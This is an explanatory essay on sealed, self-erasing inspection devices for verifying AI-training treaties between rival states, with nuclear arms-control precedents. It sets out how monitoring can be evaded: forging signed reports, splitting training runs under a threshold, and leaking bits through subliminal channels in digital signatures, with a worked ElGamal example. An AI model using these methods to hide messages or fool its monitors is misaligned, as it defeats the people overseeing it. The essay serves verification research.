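# Sealed, self-erasing inspection devices for AI audits between rival states

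## What a sealed audit between rival states would have to do

A sealed audit device is proposed equipment for inspecting artificial intelligence. It would sit in a data centre in one state, examine the work of the chips there, and give a rival state a short answer to an agreed question, such as whether any training run had exceeded a limit. If anyone opened or probed the device, it would erase its secrets. Researchers are designing such equipment for a treaty that does not yet exist, in which the United States, China or other rivals would restrict the training of AI systems. They call the party that runs the inspected computers the prover, and the party that wants evidence the verifier. Under a two-way treaty, each state would be both prover and verifier.

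In training, computers adjust the numbers inside an AI model, its weights, until the model performs well. The best evidence about a training run is its transcript, which consists of the data, code, settings and saved copies of the weights that someone else would need to repeat the run. A verifier could use the transcript to establish exactly how much training took place, but much of what would prove compliance is also worth stealing. The verifier could keep the model, because a copy of the weights works as well as the original, and a competitor could learn from the code and data how to build the next model.

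*Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 War on the Rocks essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, takes this dilemma from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can expose weak points that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. This applies to AI clusters because the same chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Even to check only whether a run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask for chip counts, cabling, utilisation and network traffic, which could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computers and where the bottlenecks are.

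A sealed device is meant to examine all the evidence and give the rival state only the answer. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains why a machine might do this better than a person. Human inspectors notice and remember things unrelated to their task. With a program, both states can read every byte in advance and check that it retains only the agreed result.

### What makes training open to inspection

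An inspector who walks through a data centre learns little about what its chips have been doing. The enrichment level of uranium can show what a nuclear plant is for, but computations leave no physical traces, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out. Large-scale training is easier to detect, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* bases its case for inspecting computing power on this. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, in buildings whose size and resource use are hard to conceal. Governments can also count chips and restrict their sale, which they cannot easily do with data or algorithms. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

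Large training runs also differ from inference, the other main use of AI chips, in which a finished model answers its users. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* of its verification research notes that large-scale training needs very fast links between groups of chips. Verifiers with temporary access to sample workloads could also learn which patterns of power draw and network traffic go with innocent use. MIRI adds that these signs are hard to rely on when an opponent is trying to disguise them, especially as developers get better at spreading one run over many smaller sites. The difficulty of relying on outside signs is the argument for putting an inspection device inside the data center.

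### A data centre of 100,000 chips

An example makes the designs easier to compare. A data centre has 100,000 AI chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and "useful" excludes the time a chip spends waiting for data. The treaty requires the prover to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP. The whole site does 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so a run using every chip reaches the threshold after 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds.

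| Chips at work | FLOP a second | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (whole site) | 4 × 10^19 | 2.9 days |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^18 | 29 days |
| 1,000 (1% of the site) | 4 × 10^17 | 289 days |
| 1 | 4 × 10^14 | about 790 years |

A run that breaks this treaty needs more hardware than an office could hold, but a thousand chips in a corner of a very large hall could do it. The site could complete about 126 threshold-sized runs in a year, so one hidden run would use less than 1% of its annual capacity. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating a site's FLOP from its electricity supply, but concede that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. At this site, a 1% error in the estimate would be enough to hide the run.

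The rule is close to the reference case in War on the Rocks, where the United States and China must declare in advance any run that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. The threshold would quickly become outdated. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says the computing power behind frontier training doubles roughly every six months, or increases sixteenfold in two years.

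A FLOP count is also a fairly modest requirement. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (MIRI working draft, 2026), Cankaya expects such totals to be too coarse for many rules that states might want, such as a ban on certain uses of a permitted model. Checking those rules would require evidence about each workload the chips run.

### Four requirements

The dilemma leads to four requirements, which together make a test for any design.

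The device's report has to be true even though the prover controls the building, the power, the cables and most of the software. Switching the device off would not help a prover cheat, because the verifier would notice the missing report. As Cankaya observes, a malicious prover must also get the monitoring hardware to produce plausible false output. In the example, the device would have to sign "no undeclared run above 10^25 FLOP" when there had been one.

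A sealed audit has to cover all the activity. A true report on 99,000 of 100,000 chips is of little use if the other thousand are training a model. The device must also add up the parts of a single training run, since a prover could stop a run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, save the weights, and resume a month later under another name. No device at the declared site can detect chips that the prover never declared. This is one reason why RAND researchers want at least six layers of verification, as Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports.

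A sealed audit must leak nothing beyond the agreed result, and even a narrow result carries information. One yes-or-no answer a day for a whole site comes to 365 bits a year, while one a day for each of 100,000 chips comes to 36.5 million. War on the Rocks warns that a series of apparently harmless reports, combined with satellite images and hiring records, could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's chips. Future analytic systems might also extract more from reports the verifier has stored. The verifier has secrets to protect too. In Harack's example, a test of whether a model knows about biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a prover who saw the questions beforehand could train the model to pass.

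Neither side should have to trust the other's hardware. A device built by the verifier may contain a hidden channel for stealing secrets, and one built by the prover may issue false reports. Buying from a neutral party is not an easy solution, because a third party that everyone trusts is hard to find, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes. Taking the device apart does not easily solve the problem either. Cankaya treats every digital chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side that relies on it made it domestically.

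These requirements conflict with one another. Extra sensors help with truth and coverage, but each is another way secrets could leak. A War on the Rocks essay proposes monitoring channels that let the prover itself check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Whether anyone can build such a channel for AI computing against a hostile state "remains conjecture", according to the essay.

### The basic tools

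Most designs combine the same few techniques, including the hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. The prover gives the verifier the hash of today's training records but keeps the records. If the prover later produces altered records, their hash will not match the original. A verifier who can guess what a file contains could hash the guess and compare, so a careful prover adds a long random number to the file before hashing it.

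A sealed device would put a digital signature on each report using a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the holder of the private key signed the report and that nobody has changed it since. The reports could be trusted only while that one private key stayed secret. MIRI warns that present chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key and using it to fake the chip's location. A prover who extracted a sealed device's key in the same way could forge an audit report.

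In attestation, a chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash, and a distant party compares that hash with the hash of the approved program. Companies already do something similar routinely within their own operations. Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the word more broadly, for assurances about a model's fairness or performance, but in the audit designs it refers only to checking which program a chip has loaded.

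A secure enclave is a part of a processor that runs code shielded from the machine's owner. Using an enclave with attestation, two rivals could agree on a program, feed it the prover's model and the verifier's test, and each learn only the final result. Recent AI chips offer a version of this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the technology is unlikely to protect secrets from every state-level attacker.

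Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In principle, a prover could show that the run behind a hash commitment used fewer than 10^25 FLOP without revealing any records. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI at present. The coverage requirement would remain even if the proofs became more efficient, because a proof about one committed run gives the verifier no information about a run that the prover never committed.

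### Cheating in secret

How secure all this must be depends on the opponent. Cryptographers have typically assumed either a semi-honest party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, or a malicious one, which may do anything. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* argued that in many settings the semi-honest assumption is too weak, while full protection against malicious parties is excessive and inefficient. It defined a covert adversary, which may break the rules in any way but does not want to be caught. Protocols designed for this adversary only have to give the honest side a good chance of detecting cheating.

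Cankaya applies this to states. Deterrence works when p × C > G, where p is the probability of detection, C is the cheating state's loss if exposed, and G is its expected gain from cheating.

A small number of random checks can satisfy the inequality. Suppose the prover's records cover all 2.4 million chip-hours a day at the example site, false entries hide forbidden work in 1% of those chip-hours, and checking a false entry always exposes it. The probability that n random checks all miss the false entries is 0.99^n. After 29 checks the chance of detection is about 25%, which is just enough to deter cheating if the loss from exposure is four times the value of the hidden run. After 300 checks it is about 95%, and those checks cover little more than a ten-thousandth of the day's work, whereas ruling out cheating altogether would require checking all of it.

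Whether detection deters a government depends on the size of G. War on the Rocks acknowledges that a large enough lead in AI might bring a durable and decisive advantage. If a government believes that, G may exceed any penalty its rivals can impose, and even certain detection would not deter it. Early detection would still have some value, because the other side could respond before the run was finished.

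What Cankaya calls the attribution problem also affects p. A hash mismatch does not show its own cause, which could be a covert run, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. If one honest record in a thousand fails its check for some innocent reason, 300 checks a day produce about 110 false alarms a year. Treating every mismatch as a violation will wreck the treaty, but if the verifier routinely dismisses them, a cheating state can pass off a real violation as an error. Cankaya proposes testing the system until its typical faults are known and agreeing beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. The draft does not specify the procedure. It also concedes that a state could rehearse its attacks in private on a replica of the equipment, making the real attempt less risky.

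### What "self-destructing" means

In most published designs, the device responds to tampering with zeroisation, the erasure of its secret keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version that deletes the key an AI chip needs to start up, and notes that some commercial security modules already use zeroisation. Alternatives include blowing fuses inside the chip or deleting the calibration values that its external connections need to work.

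Erasing a few hundred bits of key material can be enough, because without it nobody can read the encrypted data left in the device, and the device can sign no further reports. A verifier who took the device home could not recover the prover's files, and a prover who broke it open could not use its key to sign false reports. These protections hold only if the sensors detect the intrusion and the erasure finishes before the attacker has read the key. Erasure also brings back the attribution problem, because the verifier could not tell from the erased device whether someone had broken in or a sensor had failed.

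One literal exception is *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk. It reported tests that destroyed a processor with small explosive charges, and argued that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than zeroisation.

Nobody can be credited with inventing the "self-destructing" inspection device for AI or with coining the phrase. An early use of similar wording for AI chips is in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which describes tamper responses ranging from zeroisation to "permanent self-destruction". It lists the robustness of such measures as a problem that still needs research.

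### From the papers of 2023 to the designs of 2026

The idea grew out of arms-control research. CSET's *AI Verification*, a forerunner from Georgetown University, defined AI verification as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations. In 2023 Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, drew lessons for AI treaties from nuclear inspections, and Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store hashes of their memory from random moments so that an auditor could later check a developer's account of a training run against them. Wasil and colleagues set out ten methods in August 2024, from satellite images to chips that report unauthorised use. A month later the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed AI chips with built-in, tamper-resistant enforcement of rules that several states could set together. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements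 About AI Development* (2025), which first appeared in November 2024, were more cautious and expected low-tech methods to be critical if states needed verification soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposed combining narrow-purpose devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides would verify, and described this as possible within a few years of serious effort. Cankaya's 2026 draft goes furthest in reducing the need for trust, as it tries to avoid any digital chip that both sides must trust, but the design has not been built.

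No published source shows a device of this kind in use between states. Free Times names two start-ups working on parts of the problem. Lucid Computing writes software for secure enclaves on AI chips, and Amodo Design re-executes portions of a workload to check it. Both approaches depend on the goodwill of the inspected party, according to the outlet. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written in November, still describes the available mechanisms as uneven in maturity and in need of research and testing. A month earlier, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI-risk firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to make sure of a Chinese halt does not exist today. Diplomacy has not produced a specification either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,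 2026) reports that neither government explained how that agreement would work.

Experts disagree widely about how far off such a device is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a range of estimates for hardware that would satisfy rival states. The most optimistic is that it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, from August 2026, argues that states need not wait for it, because inspectors with wide access to digital records, staff and machines could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That may well be right about detection, but it requires the inspected state to accept that exposure, and a state willing to do so would have little use for a sealed device.

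## Sealed monitors in nuclear arms control

By 1962, governments negotiating a nuclear test ban were already discussing the use of sealed machines to monitor compliance. Seismologists at the time could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Soviet leaders considered it "tantamount to espionage" to check military activities before any disarmament had taken place.

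### Three inspections or seven

According to Time's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections in August 1960, while the United States had suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

Automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", seemed to offer a possible alternative to inspections. Soviet and American scientists endorsed them at a conference in September 1962, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that he found this encouraging. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that the stations could not replace inspections, because American scientists knew too little about Soviet earthquakes. Kennedy told Khrushchev that they would need many more stations than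 the two or three Khrushchev had mentioned.

A misunderstanding then made matters worse. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had held two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. That December, Khrushchev accepted what he took to be Dean's offer of two to four inspections a year. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas with few earthquakes. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, and the Soviet Union said it might agree to two or three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that the February figures were a tacit American admission that a treaty needed very few inspections.

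The gap also made little difference to detection. If 100 tremors a year had remained unexplained and inspectors had chosen among them at random, one secret test would have had a 3% chance of a visit under the Soviet figure and 7% under the American one. Inspectors would have improved those odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, but four extra visits would hardly have decided whether a government cheated.

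In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections, including those he had previously accepted. The negotiators turned to a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspectors. Over the next three decades six states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

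More sealed stations on Soviet soil might have left fewer tremors unexplained. But they would have been useful only if Washington believed their data and Moscow believed they were recording only seismic data.

### Data that the host can read but cannot forge

Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers parts of American nuclear weapons, worked on these two conditions for nearly two decades. Gustavus Simmons, who led its cryptography work, used "host" for the state with the station on its territory and "monitor" for the state that received the data. These roles correspond to the prover and the verifier in an AI audit.

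*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how the designers protected the station by putting its seismometers in a steel tube, lowering the tube down a drill hole and burying it in concrete. Digging towards the tube shakes the ground, so the seismometers are likely to record an attack. An AI audit device in a busy machine hall would not have this natural protection.

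The same chapter describes problems with relying on erasure. In tests of a control device for airborne command posts, designed to blow itself up if an enemy threatened to capture it, chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion. Engineers rewrote the software to store each key as two components more than a millimetre apart. They also feared that an attacker might use a shaped charge to disable an alarm circuit before it could erase the codes. The jet from such a charge can travel at 8,000 metres a second, crossing ten centimetres in 12.5 microseconds. The command case that accompanies the American president is thick partly to give its circuits time to react.

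Even with a secure box, both sides needed a way to trust the data. If the station encrypted its readings with a key known only to the monitor, the monitor could be confident that they were genuine. But the host could not read what was leaving its territory, and the box might be reporting on troop movements as well as earthquakes. If the host had the key, it could read the data, but it could also forge readings that showed nothing unusual. An early compromise gave the host each key immediately after the station had sent the message. The host still had to trust the box until each message ended, and by the end of a long message it might be too late to stop a leak.

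Public-key cryptography removed the need for this temporary trust. The station encodes each message with a secret key, and the host and monitor share a second key that can only decode. The host can read every message before passing it on but cannot produce a valid one. In an example from *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), each message contains 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeroes, and the monitor accepts a message only if those zeroes appear when it is decoded. A forger who submits a random 64-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 (2^16) chance of success. Seismic stations produced about 10^8 bits a day, too many for the one-time authentication codes then common in military systems, so the designers chose RSA, a public-key signature method.

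If an official held the secret key, a state embarrassed by a signed message could disown it by claiming that the official had defected and forged the signature. The designers therefore had both sides seal the station before it generated its own key, so that no official ever held a copy.

The monitor's engineers might still have hidden something in the box. Several proposals used a method called cut and choose, in which one side builds a batch of devices and the other dismantles a sample. If one device in ten is rigged and the other side dismantles nine at random, the rigged one is left intact one time in ten. But if the builder rigs all ten, detection depends entirely on the skill of the people taking the devices apart.

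Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) went further and chained together authentication channels supplied by different parties, so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. A forgery would go undetected only if every party colluded in it, and an outside arbiter could also check the data. Simmons declared that a complete technical solution was in hand, but his paper assumes that a sound system for collecting the data exists and that cheats can only manipulate the data afterwards. False sensor readings signed by the box would pass every cryptographic test. For a device meant to report on AI training, the hard part is collecting accurate data, which the paper takes for granted.

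Signed seismic data did gain a role in arms control. A later Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations of the international network that detects nuclear tests.

### Hidden bits in a one-bit report

According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was also considering a sealed device in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan was for giant trucks to move 100 missiles and dummy loads among the silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos.

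ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the story and ties the limit of 100 to SALT II, the 1979 arms limitation treaty. A reader objected that SALT II required no such cut, and suggested that Simmons had confused Minuteman with a later missile, the MX. The objection is sound, because SALT II capped the total number of launchers, and the Carter administration's public plan was to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. The cryptographic problem is the same for either missile.

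Spot checks would not have given an accurate enough count. Soviet inspectors opening 20 of the 1,000 silos would have found, on average, two missiles if the Americans had 100 and three if they had 150. The American designers therefore planned to put a hermetically sealed unit in every silo, with sensors to detect a missile and a mechanism to destroy the unit if anyone tampered with it. A Soviet-built cryptographic module would sign the answer, "missile" or "no missile". The Americans would pass the signed answers to Moscow without saying which silo each came from, and the Soviets would count the missiles. The proposal is the closest Cold War precedent for a sealed AI audit.

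According to ScienceBlogs, all the experts consulted had approved the protocol by the time it reached Sandia. Simmons then noticed that the signature could carry a second message. In the simplest version, the module has two secret encoding keys, and a message encoded with either one decodes correctly under the same public key. The Americans decode the answer and see only "no missile". The Soviets also decode it, then encode the result again with each secret key to see which one the module used, which gives them one hidden bit. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify a silo, because they can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

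Simmons called this a subliminal channel, and later found much roomier ones in ordinary digital signatures. Taher ElGamal's scheme shows how they work. The signer publishes a prime number p, a base w and the number k = w^u mod p, where u is secret and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, computes x = w^r mod p, and finds the y that satisfies

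m = ux + ry mod (p − 1).

The signature is the pair x and y, and anyone can check it by confirming that k^x × x^y equals w^m mod p. To hide a second message, the signer uses that message in place of the random r. A receiver who knows u can then recover the hidden message by computing r = (m − ux) ÷ y mod (p − 1).

For example, with p = 23, w = 5 and u = 3, the public number k is 10. A signer who wants to hide the number 7 in a signature on the message 10 gets x = 17 and y = 13. Both sides of the public check equal 9, so the signature is valid. Someone who knows u can recover the 7 by computing (10 − 51) ÷ 13 mod 22. No one else can tell whether the signer chose 7 as a secret message or at random.

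The receiver does not always need the signer's secret. With the Digital Signature Algorithm, a later standard, a dishonest device can try random numbers until an agreed part of the signature matches the bits it wants to send. Sending ten bits takes about a thousand attempts, which a modern chip could make very quickly.

The National Security Agency, which had worked on the protocol, accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends signing with a deterministic scheme such as RSA, which uses no random number. Each message then has exactly one valid signature, so the signature offers no choice in which to hide a bit. The host also has to remove the choices in timing, message length, error codes and requests to resend, for instance by relaying every report through its own equipment in a fixed format at a fixed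 hour.

A device that sends only a verdict can therefore leak secrets. By 1998, Simmons estimated that a common type of digital signature could hide a couple of hundred bits. At 200 bits per signature, an AI audit device that signed one verdict a day could leak a 256-bit encryption key in two days. It would be far too slow to leak the weights of a large model, which run to trillions of bits, but a spy who had already stolen an encrypted copy would need only the key.

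### Inspectors at the factory gate

The missile counters never went into service. Simmons attributed this to their cost, not to the flaw he had found. A decade later the two governments chose a much simpler arrangement, in which they stationed inspectors at a factory gate.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of these, the SS-20, and still produced the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

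The inspectors measured the canisters that left the factory and could have a few of them opened each year. They also had an X-ray scanner, CargoScan, to examine part of the missile inside its canister. They did not need to see how the factory made its missiles. Even this limited inspection led to a disagreement in March 1990 over how to operate the scanner, which ended with Soviet crews driving missiles out of the plant without a scan.

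The missiles made at Votkinsk were large and had to leave through a gate, so the inspectors could count them without learning much about what was inside. A similar check might work for AI chips leaving a factory, but not for a training run, because a forbidden model could leave the building on a storage drive.

### Measuring a warhead behind a barrier

Inspectors need to get close to a container to confirm that it holds a warhead. Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons that distinguish a real weapon from a dummy, but a detailed gamma spectrum also reveals the composition of the plutonium and something about the weapon's design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement inside a closed box and shows only an agreed result, usually as a red or green light.

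Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to bring weapon plutonium under international inspection without revealing classified shapes or compositions. A closed box would check only whether a container held plutonium, whether the mixture of isotopes was weapons grade, and whether the mass was above an agreed threshold. At Los Alamos in August 2000, American laboratories showed a Russian delegation a related system that checked six such attributes. If anyone opened the cabinet, a watchdog circuit cut the power, which cleared the computer's working memory. Russian engineers at Sarov built another system, the AVNG, and demonstrated it to American colleagues in June 2009. The demonstrations showed that a closed box could take the measurements and display only pass-or-fail lights. The IAEA never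 used the equipment to inspect warhead components under a treaty.

The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and British officials the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium, so both teams could see everything without breaching secrecy rules. The two countries also designed an information barrier with deliberately simple electronics and a red or green light. Because they designed it together, each side understood what the device was supposed to do, but this could not show that the device used in an inspection matched the design.

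Arms control engineers divide this problem into two tasks. Certification assures the host that the equipment is safe and will leak nothing secret. Authentication assures the inspector that it measures correctly and shows the true result. Either side can be satisfied if it has the device to itself for long enough, but this makes the other side suspicious. A host that has the device last could add a switch that turns the light green on command, and an inspector that has it last could add a hidden memory. After the measurement, the host will not let the inspector take the device home to examine it, because some of the secret may still be in it.

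Cut and choose helps here as it did with the seismic stations. The host can supply several identical devices, and the inspector can pick one for the measurement and another to take away. The second device never goes near a warhead, so the inspector can dismantle it freely. But the inspector must still be able to recognise a malicious chip by examining it. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a circuit by changing only the impurities in a few transistors, leaving its wiring and visible layout unchanged.

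*Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a Princeton prototype of an information barrier that uses an old processor to make the chip easier to trust. The processor, the 6502, dates from 1975 and powered the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, and hobbyists have mapped its circuitry from photographs. Its designers could hardly have planted a back door for a warhead inspection that nobody would propose for decades. The prototype recorded gamma rays from laboratory sources and compared them with a stored template. Using an old chip deals quite well with the fear of a back door in the original design, but less well with substitution, since a state could make a new chip and print a 1970s date on it. Inspectors would still need to examine samples.

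None of these projects produced electronics that a nuclear-armed host and a rival inspector both certified for use on real warheads under a treaty. Cankaya's rule for AI audits, that each side trusts only the digital chips it has made itself, responds to the same difficulty.

### Comparing warheads without recording them

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies the logic of zero-knowledge proofs to a physical object, so that the secret never enters the electronics. The inspector learns whether two warheads are the same and, if they are, nothing else about them.

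The host places a warhead between a source of high-energy neutrons and an array of detectors. More neutrons get through where the warhead is thin or light than where it is thick or dense, so the array would normally record an image of the interior. The detectors need no electronics because they are small containers of gel in which a passing neutron can leave a visible bubble.

Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the detectors to neutrons until together they hold the negative of the image the host expects. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles per detector. A detector behind a thin part of the warhead, where the host expects 700 more, starts with about 300. One behind a thick part, where the host expects 200 more, starts with about 800. If the warhead is genuine, both should show about 1,000 after the measurement, and the inspector sees a featureless image.

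Random variation does not give the secret away. Bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Adding a Poisson count with an average of 300 to one with an average of 700 gives a Poisson count with an average of 1,000, and so does adding 800 to 200. Both detectors therefore vary by about 32 bubbles either way, the square root of 1,000, so the inspector cannot tell which was behind the thin part.

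The host could cheat by preparing the negative of a fake warhead and presenting the fake. The protocol guards against this by comparing the item with a warhead that the inspector already has reason to believe is real, such as one taken at random from a deployed missile. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead. A host with one fake has to prepare one set for the fake and the other for the real warhead, and there is a 50% chance that the inspector will swap them and expose the mismatch. After five independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

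The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues (2016), in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, tested it with real neutrons and bubble detectors on arrangements of metal cubes. The detectors showed whether two arrangements matched without revealing the pattern in either. This is good evidence for the physics, but metal cubes are very different from a warhead in a military facility. If the host accidentally misaligns a genuine warhead, the picture is no longer flat, and its bumps carry information about the secret design. The method also cannot confirm that the reference warhead was real.

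### The record, and what carries over to AI

Nuclear verification has a better record than the history of these devices might suggest. Baker's 2023 review covered treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely adopted verification system had no known major failure. A few states attempted serious violations, and the systems detected every publicly known attempt, though the record would not include violations that nobody discovered.

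Detecting a violation did not always save the treaty. Years after the inspectors had left Votkinsk, the United States discovered that Russia had developed a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The systems with this good record relied mainly on satellites, human inspectors, simple measurements and sensor networks. Information barriers contributed nothing to it, because no treaty has used one to verify warheads. Arms control therefore offers an AI agreement between the United States and China a precedent for rivals verifying each other's compliance, but not for doing so with a sealed computer that examines one side's most valuable secrets.

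For decades, IAEA inspections focused on the nuclear facilities that states declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite the inspections, which pushed governments to strengthen the rules. An AI treaty that put perfect devices in every declared data centre could still miss secret ones. Baker still sees a benefit in starting with an incomplete system, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

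Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI chips would be no worse than those that arms control has managed. That preparation includes developing secure ways to inspect chips without revealing the user's secrets. Much of Baker's optimism depends on meeting this requirement, which also stopped the warhead projects from reaching a treaty.

This requirement is harder to meet for AI training. A warhead is a fixed object, so inspectors can compare it with a template today and expect it to look much the same next year. A training run changes from hour to hour, and a laboratory has little reason to repeat one exactly, so inspectors have no reference run to compare it with. An AI audit also has to cover weeks or months of past work, while a warhead inspection only has to establish what the object is that day.

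Leaks also matter more in AI audits than in warhead inspections. Anyone who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, while a nuclear power that learned the shape of a rival's warhead would still have to manufacture it.

AI audits have one advantage over warhead inspections. A prover can commit to its training records by hashing them, which is impossible with a warhead, and a verifier can later have part of the training repeated. The prover's earlier commitment then replaces the template.

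However, the kind of chip Princeton chose for its simplicity is too slow to repeat the work. A 6502 running at its original one megahertz carries out at most 500,000 instructions a second. Each AI chip in the example data centre does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 800 million for every instruction on the 6502. An inspection device that keeps up with even a small sample of that work needs modern chips. Neither state can easily examine these, which is a problem unless the design lets each side use its own.

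## A tamper-responding processor attached to every AI chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would seal every AI chip in a case with a second, smaller chip that inspects its work. Both states would rely on the same modern inspection chip, and its designers would publish the plans so that either side could check the chip against them. According to a 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, bypassing the device's checks, even by sophisticated tampering, should leave the AI chip permanently inoperable. Governments should also be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

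David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, proposed the original concept. He wanted devices that would enforce agreed rules on their own, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. ARIA then commissioned three reports, which appeared in April 2025 and gave up part of this idea. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), points out that a chip cannot observe malicious intent, and that nobody could justify so much trust in hardware without long experience of using it. Its broader definition includes devices that only verify, by signing statements about a chip's past work and leaving any punishment to governments. The choice between reporting and enforcing affects most of the design, including what should happen when someone opens the case.

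### Between the chip and the network

Each case holds an AI chip, its memory and the inspection chip, known as the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detail on a version in which data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through an "interlock", a component on the main data path. The guarantee processor can read the traffic at the interlock without relying on the AI chip to report it. It can also block the traffic to enforce a rule without damaging anything.

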